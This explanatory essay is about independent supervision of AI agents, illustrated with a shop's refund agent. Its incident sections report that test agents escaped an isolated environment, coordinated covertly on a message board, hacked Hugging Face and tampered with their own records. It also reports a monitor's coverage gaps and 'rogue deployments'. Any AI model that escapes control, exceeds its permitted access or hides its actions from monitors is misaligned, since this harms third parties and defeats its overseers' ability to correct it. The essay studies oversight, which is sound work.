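Gartner, a research and advisory company, has promoted the term "guardian agents" for AI that supervises other AI. Its *Guardian Agents will Capture 10-15% of the Agentic AI Market by 2030* (2025) describes them as technologies that support trustworthy and secure interactions with AI and can redirect or block an agent's actions. It divides them into reviewers, which check content; monitors, which track actions so that people or other AI can follow up; and protectors, which change or block actions while an agent is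 running.

The title's forecast of "at least 10 to 15%" of the market is a prediction about sales, so it doesn't show that the products work. Many potential buyers had little to supervise at the time. In Gartner's May 2025 webinar poll of 147 technology leaders, 24% had deployed a few agents and another 4% more than a dozen.

Gartner published its first market guide to guardian agents on February 25, 2026. An article in The Hacker News quotes the guide's definition: they "supervise AI agents, helping ensure agent actions align with goals and boundaries". The guide requires three capabilities:

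- **Visibility and traceability:** following what each agent does.
- **Continuous assurance and evaluation:** checking that agents remain secure and compliant.
- **Runtime inspection and enforcement:** making sure that actions match the organisation's intentions, goals and policies while the agent is running.

These roughly correspond to observability, judgement and intervention.

The guide says companies will need "independent guardian agent layers" that work across clouds, platforms and data, mainly because no single provider can enforce rules once agents call tools and delegate tasks elsewhere. But it found that deployments were "mainly prototypes or pilots", so there was little experience to show whether such a layer works at scale.

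The guide lists six ways to deliver guardian agents. Orchid Security, which contributed the article, sees a weakness in each:

| Delivery model | Weakness, according to Orchid |
|---|---|
| Standalone oversight platform | Often better at observing than intervening |
| Gateway that agents' traffic passes through | Misses traffic that goes around it, and can become a bottleneck |
| Module inside the agent's platform or close to its model | Usually covers only that environment |
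| Extension of the software that coordinates agents | Works only if the company runs its agents through that software |
| Local checks combined with analysis in the cloud | Hard to build well |
| Shared standards and interfaces | Too immature to rely on |

A module inside the agent's own platform can count as a guardian agent, so a product with that label isn't necessarily independent. A buyer should ask which model the product uses, which systems it can see and whether it can stop an action.

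Wayfound, which sells AI supervision, puts more emphasis on business aims. Its chief executive, Tatyana Mamut, argues in *Guardian agents keep AI workforces aligned in production* (Zigler, 2026) that a supervisor should be completely separate from the agent's framework and the platform used to build it. Otherwise, she says, the system is grading its own work. Her supervisor would keep a record of what managers had approved and which phrases had annoyed customers, then use it to judge whole conversations.

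Mamut is right that a supervisor needs to know the business, but that doesn't require a separate platform. The agent's vendor could store the same memory, and an outside product would have to get it from the same managers. The article's other evidence is weaker. It says that Google and OpenAI face lawsuits because their agents violated guardrails, but it gives no details of the cases, and a lawsuit doesn't prove that the violations happened.

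Wayfound also offers a tool that lets agents supervise themselves. Mamut's own agent uses it every 24 hours to check whether it has followed her rules. The check may be a useful reminder, but it is close to the self-grading she warns about. At the shop, about 6,700 requests would pass between checks.

Gartner sells research in this market, and Orchid and Wayfound sell products. All three benefit if companies decide that an agent's built-in controls aren't enough. Vendors of those controls have the opposite interest. None of these articles compares how many failures independent and built-in supervisors stop, so the commercial case rests mostly on the argument about coverage.

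### Objections to an outside supervisor

**An outside supervisor sees less than the developer.** It usually gets only the records that the vendor shares, while the developer can examine the model's internal activity. That access can be worth more than independence. In Gorbett and colleagues' experiment, pairs of models accepted the same false claim 13.3% of the time in their written answers, while pairs of classifiers that read internal activity did so 9.1% of the time. The classifiers did better because they were more accurate, even though their mistakes were at least as correlated as those in the written answers.

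The usual reply is that an outside supervisor can see things the developer can't. For refunds this is largely true, because most of the relevant context is in the shop's own systems. But an outside supervisor can't see problems that show up only inside the model, such as signs that an agent is concealing its reasons. The shop should ask the vendor to share warnings from the vendor's own monitoring, and combine them with what the shop knows.

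**It adds delay and cost.** Gardhouse and colleagues point out that oversight can be expensive enough to undermine the reason for using an autonomous agent. The delay is easier to reduce than the cost because, as Shi and DiFranzo suggest, steps that only read data may not need to be interrupted. If each check takes two seconds, checking all three tool calls extends the refund run from 11 seconds to 17, while checking only the payment extends it to 13.

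Whether a more independent supervisor is worth its cost depends on how much more fraud it stops. In the earlier calculation, a supervisor from a different model family stopped 18 more fraudulent refunds a month. At $180 each, that saves $3,240, or about 1.6 cents for each of the month's 200,000 requests. If the different model adds more than 1.6 cents to the cost of each check, or holds up more honest customers, the shop may be better off with a supervisor from the agent's own family. The shop also has to decide whether to pay refunds unchecked or hold about 270 requests an hour when the outside system breaks down.

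**A supervisor that covers every platform needs broad access.** It has to read customer data from all of them, and it may hold credentials that can stop the business. An attacker who takes it over could do more damage than by taking over the refund agent alone. The supervisor also reads the same customer messages as the agent, so a message with hidden instructions could mislead both.

Orchid recommends giving agents only the access they need and only for as long as they need it, and the shop can apply the same rule to a supervisor. If the supervisor can hold payments but not make them, an attacker who controls it could delay refunds or approve improper ones, but could not steal money unless the agent made the payment. Limited permissions therefore address much of the concern about theft. They do less for privacy, because the supervisor needs the customer's history to check a refund.

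An AI supervisor needs supervision too, because the reasons for not trusting an AI agent to work alone seem to apply to it as well. *The CASE Framework* (2026) calls the danger of leaving it unsupervised an "ungoverned governor". The paper recommends measuring how quickly cases reach a person, how well the controls perform in drills and how good the automatic checks are. It would also let teams supervise their own agents within company-wide limits, so that a central team doesn't become a bottleneck.

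The refund supervisor has a narrower job than the agent, which makes it easier for people to check, so the shop doesn't need an endless chain of supervisors. Another AI above it would help less, because Kohli's results suggest that the new layer would often miss the same things. *The CASE Framework* recommends timed drills every quarter, so the shop could repeat its test with a known bad refund and time how long someone takes to pause the agent. The drill is useful only if whoever runs it is willing to report a bad result.

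## Should the supervisor be independent of the people who build and run the agent?

Suppose the manager of the shop's customer-service department earns a bonus for keeping the refund agent's cost per request down, and the vendor earns a fee for every request the agent handles. Both know the agent well enough to supervise it, but both would lose money by pausing it when a drill goes badly or a pattern of refunds looks wrong. Switching the AI supervisor to another company's model doesn't remove this conflict of interest if the same manager still reads its reports.

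### Technical, managerial and financial independence

Software engineers faced this question long before AI agents. In independent verification and validation (IV&V), people outside a project check that its software meets the requirements and does what its users need. The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, call independence the "most misunderstood" characteristic of the practice. They define it as the checking team's freedom to work "without interference or restraint" and judge it on technical, managerial and financial dimensions.

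The engineering association IEEE explains each dimension in its standard 1012 for checking software (IEEE, 2004). The current edition also covers hardware and whole systems (IEEE, 2025).

| Independence | What it requires | At the shop |
|---|---|---|
| **Technical** | The checkers took no part in development and form their own view of the problem | The supervisor did not write the agent's instructions |
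| **Managerial** | A separate organisation chooses what to examine and reports its findings without the developers' approval | The supervisor chooses which refunds to read and reports to the shop's owner |
| **Financial** | The developers do not control the checkers' budget | The supervisor's pay does not depend on the cost per request |

A supervisor can have one kind of independence without the others. If the customer-service manager hires a consultancy and can dismiss it, the consultants may be technically independent but still depend on the manager for their fee. A compliance officer who is on the shop's payroll but answers to the owner could be freer to report bad news.

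The 2004 standard also grades several ways of organising verification. The lowest grade goes to "embedded" verification, in which checkers from the developer's own organisation work beside the development team. AI companies now use the same word for outside evaluators who work on their premises. These evaluators have a different employer, but they also work alongside the people whose work they judge.

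NASA runs its checks from a separate facility in West Virginia. According to NASA's software handbook, the checkers send their conclusions to other stakeholders as well as to the project team, which makes it harder for a project manager to withhold a bad result. A Malaysian government guide, *Section 2.2 Definition of V&V and IV&V*, requires independence at every stage from requirements to maintenance, including after the software is in use.

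Not every field adopted independent checks. Arthur and Nance (2000), in *Verification and Validation Without Independence*, called their absence "a recipe for failure" and reported little concern about it among people who build computer simulations. The National Academies warn that tight deadlines and budgets can push managers to cut independent checks just when a project needs more of them.

### Internal auditors and banks' model reviewers

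Many companies already employ internal auditors to criticise their colleagues' work. The head of internal audit typically reports to the board, which also approves their appointment and pay. The Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international body, presumes that auditors have lost their objectivity about any activity they were responsible for in the past 12 months. If a clerk who ran an AI refund agent joins the audit team in March, a colleague should audit that agent until the following March.

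Banks have long used statistical models to decide who gets a loan and how much the bank could lose. In 2011 the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued guidance calling for "effective challenge" of these models. They meant critical analysis by objective, informed people who could get the models changed. It was guidance rather than law, and it made effective challenge depend on:

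- **incentives**, which are stronger when the reviewer is separate from the developers and the bank's pay practices reward criticism;
- **competence**, the technical knowledge to find what is wrong;
- **influence**, enough standing in the bank that managers act on the criticism.

The regulators saw independence as a way to get the incentives right, and wanted to judge it by what reviewers actually did. They accepted that developers and users could do some of the checking if an independent party critically reviewed it. The shop could divide the work the same way. The vendor, which knows the software best, could run the daily checks, and someone independent of the vendor could examine how it ran them and what it left out.

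### How an interest changes a verdict

The argument for independence is that people who gain from keeping an agent running tend to judge its risks leniently. A supervisor outside their chain of command has less of that incentive, and should therefore object to some faults that they let pass. These objections protect customers only if the supervisor can see the evidence and can either stop the agent or make someone else stop it.

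This can happen even if everyone is honest. As with holding a single refund, the right threshold for pausing the agent depends on what each mistake costs. If a pause costs C and leaving a serious fault running costs L, pausing is cheaper on average when the chance of a fault is above C / L. If the shop pauses the agent for a day, clerks must decide about 6,700 requests by hand. At two minutes each, that takes about 220 hours, which costs roughly $6,000 at $27 an hour. If a serious fault would cost $60,000, the shop should pause the agent whenever the chance of one is above 10%.

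The customer-service manager faces different costs. Suppose a pause would cut the manager's bonus by $500, and a fault discovered later would cost the manager $1,000. The manager's threshold for pausing is then 50%. If the chance of a fault is 30%, pausing the agent would be better for the shop but worse for the manager. The manager also has a reason to settle on a low estimate of that chance when the evidence is ambiguous.

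An independent supervisor can instead pause the agent too often. Suppose an outside supervisor would lose $1,000 for missing a fault but only $20 for an unnecessary pause. That supervisor will pause the agent whenever the chance of a fault is above about 2%, even when it would be rational for the shop to accept the risk. Removing the manager's interest therefore isn't enough, because the supervisor needs a reason to avoid both kinds of mistake.

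The best evidence that payment affects auditors' findings comes from a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and those auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had some readings checked again. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

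The auditors in both groups came from outside firms, so being an outsider did not protect the first group from pressure. But the experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the method of payment. An emissions reading is also easier to recheck than a judgement about whether an agent treated a customer fairly.

The need for authority is easier to establish. In May 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR concluded that the agents AI companies use internally plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without their company's permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had given METR non-public information for the assessment. METR expected such deployments to become much harder to shut down in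 the coming months, but it had no power to make any of the four companies act.

### What OpenAI's staff noticed before the Hugging Face attack

Between July 11 and 13, 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, in an environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate from the internet. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes what its staff knew and when.

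| Date in 2026 | What people saw or did |
|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An OpenAI team sees an agent use an improvised message board, and sees cases of forbidden internet access |
| June 27 | After a security alert, on-call staff trace the activity to an ExploitGym run and the message board. They advise that nobody needs to stop the run |
| July 4–6 | The agents' activity knocks out an internal service. Responders find that someone has taken administrator control of it, then rebuild it |
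| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces a security incident |
| July 19–20 | Another alert leads OpenAI to its own agents, and it stops the ExploitGym runs |
| July 21 | OpenAI publicly accepts responsibility |

The first sighting came more than six weeks before the break-in. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that on July 17, after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI found evidence that the attackers were its own agents.

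Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that work continued in July because OpenAI believed its repairs after the July 4 outage had been enough. The leaders responsible for the response did not know about the message board or understand its importance, although one group of colleagues had seen it in May and another had investigated it on June 27. They repaired the damaged service without realising that agents in separate runs had been working together.

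OpenAI had software that checked models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, and used it on many training runs and on most of its staff's work with coding agents. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the software did not cover these tests. It estimates that the current version of the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be generous, since OpenAI improved its methods for reviewing such behaviour with hindsight.

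Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, was less forgiving, telling Fortune that closely watching agents' logs and traces is "101 of agent monitoring, especially at the frontier" (*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). He had reason to be critical because OpenAI's agents had attacked his company, but OpenAI has since made the monitoring compulsory for tests of this kind.

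It is harder to say who could have stopped the run. The on-call staff gave advice on June 27. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, which suggests that its staff did not have clear rules at the time. Under the new rules, people who respond to an alert may end the experiment themselves. For the most severe alerts, they are expected to pause it unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, whereas the responders in June could let the run continue without proving that it was safe.

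OpenAI's technical report says some early signals "could" have triggered an earlier response, while its blog post of the same day says they "should" have.

None of these accounts shows that commercial pressure influenced the advice on June 27 or the restart on July 7. OpenAI had an obvious interest in finishing its tests, but the decisions would also make sense if the people making them didn't know enough. The company didn't always put its interests first. On July 25 it stopped all training and use of the main model involved. It later paused some other training for two weeks, and its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold in late August, at what it describes as significant cost. But by then the evidence was overwhelming and the public knew about the attack.

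The incident is therefore stronger evidence that supervisors need access and authority than that people with a stake in the outcome judge leniently. A supervisor outside the testing team who had seen the May and June reports and could have refused the restart would have had a good chance of preventing the attack. An outsider without that access would have first heard of a problem on July 16.

Hugging Face reports that it cut off the intruders on July 13, six days before the alert that led OpenAI to the cause. It had its own logs, a strong reason to check them and the power to block access to its own systems. Customers and payment companies are in a similar position with the shop, and may notice a fault that nobody there is looking for.

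### What carries over to an agent in use

OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure how well the models could hack, and the main model was never intended for release. The company later found, in its own measurements, that giving a model the instructions and software of its public products could reduce the model's tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Even if that figure is only roughly right, the July attack is weak evidence of how often a refund agent will misbehave.

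The organisational failures are easier to reproduce. For example, a clerk might notice the refund agent following notes left by the shop's chat agent. A month later, a fraud analyst investigates a burst of odd payments and decides that the agent can keep running. The next week the system crashes, and an engineer repairs it and turns the agent back on. Each person responds sensibly to what they saw, but nobody connects the three events.

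Other companies face this risk too. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also broken into real systems during tests.

A deployed agent can make the problem worse. OpenAI built, tested and ran its agents, so all the warnings before July 11 were inside one company. With the refund agent, the vendor has the technical records, the shop has the complaints and the payment company sees where the money goes. Turning off the agent also delays real customers, so more people will argue for keeping it on. Restarting it therefore deserves as much care as stopping it. Before a restart, the shop could require approval from someone who has no urgent need for the agent and has read every alert since the last approval.

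### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI let outsiders investigate the agents' behaviour after the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of the investigation in unusual detail. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR. Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, and took part under contract to METR.

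They spent six days on site. The original plan was for two days at the end of July, with about 285 transcripts of agents' runs. When they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice in August and eventually gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. Nine OpenAI researchers talked to them in some depth. They could request data but couldn't retrieve it from OpenAI's systems themselves, and they couldn't run the main model, which OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers.

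The agreement set seven questions, one of them added at OpenAI's request, about the period from June 26 to July 13. It excluded:

- the sightings in May and the agents' later activity inside OpenAI's systems;
- whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, and how the behaviour arose in training;
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances;
- how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and how far the security breach went;
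- the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs.

The investigators could therefore tell the public a lot about the agents but almost nothing about the people supervising them. They did not check the claims in OpenAI's technical report or see it before publication. The account of what staff noticed in May and who advised what in June relies on OpenAI's own statements.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. It allowed thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, down from more than a hundred in the private version. The investigators had some protection because they could open their report with a statement on whether the redactions mattered. They wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. OpenAI commented on drafts, and the investigators changed some of the structure, emphasis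 and tone in response.

METR took no fee, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. In a footnote, the investigators admit they also worried that their report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that such concerns "impacted judgment calls we made while navigating the drafting, editing and redaction process". They stand by their substantive conclusions.

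| Independence | What supported it | What limited it |
|---|---|---|
| **Technical** | The investigators had no part in the tests and did their own analysis | OpenAI assembled the data, and one of its models did much of the reading |
| **Managerial** | They wrote their own report and could state whether redactions mattered | OpenAI set the dates, had to agree to the questions and could redact the text |
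| **Financial** | They took no fee | They used free credits, and METR wanted companies to keep inviting investigators |

The limit on technical independence may be the least obvious. People from outside a company can still share its model's blind spots if they rely on that model to investigate. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent's conduct was malicious and deceptive. They saw no sign that it lied to them, but they aren't confident they would have noticed.

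The result was much better than OpenAI's account alone. The investigators established that roughly 700 agents took part in the attack and described how some agents tried to tamper with their own records. OpenAI had agreed to let the investigators publish the scope and terms of their work, which outsiders needed to judge how independent it was.

### Objections to outside supervision

Outsiders lack context. The word "PHASEONE" kept appearing in the agents' messages. The investigators first thought it was a stage in one of the agents' joint projects, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. An employee who worked with the system every day might have known that at once, just as the shop's clerks know that refunds rise after Christmas.

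The objection is right about short visits, but insiders can also miss problems despite having context. OpenAI's staff saw the message board in May and still missed its importance. An outsider might have asked the naive question of why agents that were supposed to work alone were leaving one another notes. The sensible arrangement is to pair an insider who can explain the system with an outsider who has enough time to learn it and no stake in the answer.

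Access by invitation is a more serious problem, because the company can withdraw the invitation. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised ongoing, "employee-like" access for outside evaluators such as METR, and compared the idea to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. A bank, however, can't dismiss its regulator. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, its people are too close to those they would assess, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants.

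METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that rules for accountants would probably exclude people with such relationships from an audit. But accounting is a much larger profession. Few people can assess the most advanced AI agents, and many of them have worked, studied or lived together. Excluding them all could leave only independent evaluators who don't understand the agents they assess.

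METR's need for access to AI companies is more of a concern for its independence than its funding. METR's *Updates* record about $71 million in funding commitments over six months, so it doesn't need consultancy fees from the companies it studies. After the Hugging Face report, OpenAI let a METR employee and a Redwood employee spend three weeks trying to defeat its system for monitoring agents, and they found several new weaknesses. Publishing bad news evidently didn't end METR's relationship with OpenAI, which is reassuring, but outsiders can't tell whether a harsher report would have.

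Bringing in outsiders can also blur responsibility. If OpenAI's managers believe that METR is watching, they may watch less carefully themselves, while METR may not think of itself as the supervisor. An earlier post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, explains that METR had not meant to claim that it audited anything or provided "meaningful oversight or accountability".

OpenAI has internal bodies too. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of the company's safety leaders, makes recommendations to management, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board provides higher-level oversight. Both reviewed the investigation and the repairs, but a committee that meets after the event can't replace someone who is on duty when the alert arrives and has permission to stop the run.

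An organisation can reduce the confusion by writing down who may stop an agent, who can block a restart and who answers to anyone the agent harms. Hiring an evaluator shouldn't change who answers for the harm. The EU's AI Act, for instance, places its duties on the provider and the deployer, and the shop would still owe its customers refunds if an outside supervisor had approved every mistake.

Outsiders may also have nothing firm to check. Writing in a personal capacity a month after the investigation appeared, Cotra (2026) worries in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that people are talking about "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies before the science can support it. There is no settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to escape human control, so an auditor's verdict could be just another opinion. She would rather companies publish their evidence so that others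 can argue about it.

This matters much less for a refund agent. An outside reviewer does not need a new science of AI risk to see that a $180 payment exceeds a $150 limit, although harder questions, such as whether the agent treated a customer considerately, will still need judgement. Independent review works best where standards are clearest, and they tend to be clearer for ordinary uses than for the frontier systems that have received most of the attention.

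### Access by invitation and by law

On July 28, the day before its staff agreed terms with OpenAI, METR published a call for independent researchers to lead or review inquiries into the worst incidents, with enough access to run the models involved and analyse their training data (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*). The terms of the OpenAI investigation provided for neither. METR had already documented 44 incidents in which companies' agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results.

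In October, METR followed this with a proposal for better informing the public about the risk of losing control of advanced AI. Publication is useful in addition to access because customers, investors and legislators can put pressure on a company once they know about a problem. If an evaluator sees everything but may tell only the company, the company is free to ignore the findings.

Anthropic began to carry out its promise the same month. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announces that a METR team has started to receive employee-like access and will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic says its evaluators need expertise and should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. It has also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

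Continuous access addresses one of the main weaknesses of the July investigation. Evaluators already working inside the company could have seen the message board in May, when there was still time to act, and learned the vocabulary before they needed it. But the role Amodei described is to check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess its models. It doesn't include stopping a run, so if embedded evaluators had raised the alarm at OpenAI on June 27, OpenAI would still have decided whether to stop.

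Other experts wanted firmer terms. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also welcomed the idea of embedded evaluators. *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (The News International, 2026) describes a letter in reply, backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, that set conditions for both companies. A shared standard would save each evaluator from negotiating alone. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) mentions one, AEF-1, which METR staff helped write and which covers the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations. A voluntary standard can make weak terms easier to spot, but a company can still refuse better ones.

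Only a law can give evaluators access that the company can't take back. In the United States, Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would provide for independent verification of companies that develop advanced AI, create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and let the government block dangerous models. According to *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 article in Transformer, the revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards. Verifiers might therefore check companies largely against their own promises. This would still be useful, because a company that breaks a published promise would have to explain why. As of December 4, 2026, the bill had not become law.

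A legal right of access also creates risks. Evaluators would see trade secrets and security weaknesses, and a leak could help attackers. If the law let companies choose and pay their own verifiers, it could recreate the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. Assigning verifiers from an approved list and paying them from a common fund would remove their dependence on the companies they check, but the regulator would need enough expertise to maintain the list.

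The bill applies to developers of advanced models, so a shop with a refund agent would have to make its own arrangements, which can be modest. The owner, rather than the customer-service manager, could appoint the supervisor and set their pay. The supervisor could pause the agent without asking anyone, and once a year an outside accountant could choose 200 refunds and check how the supervisor had judged them. In a shop too small to separate these jobs, the accountant's check may be the only independent one. If the supervisor pauses the agent for a day over a false alarm, the shop loses about $6,000. It should accept an occasional loss of that size without punishing the supervisor.
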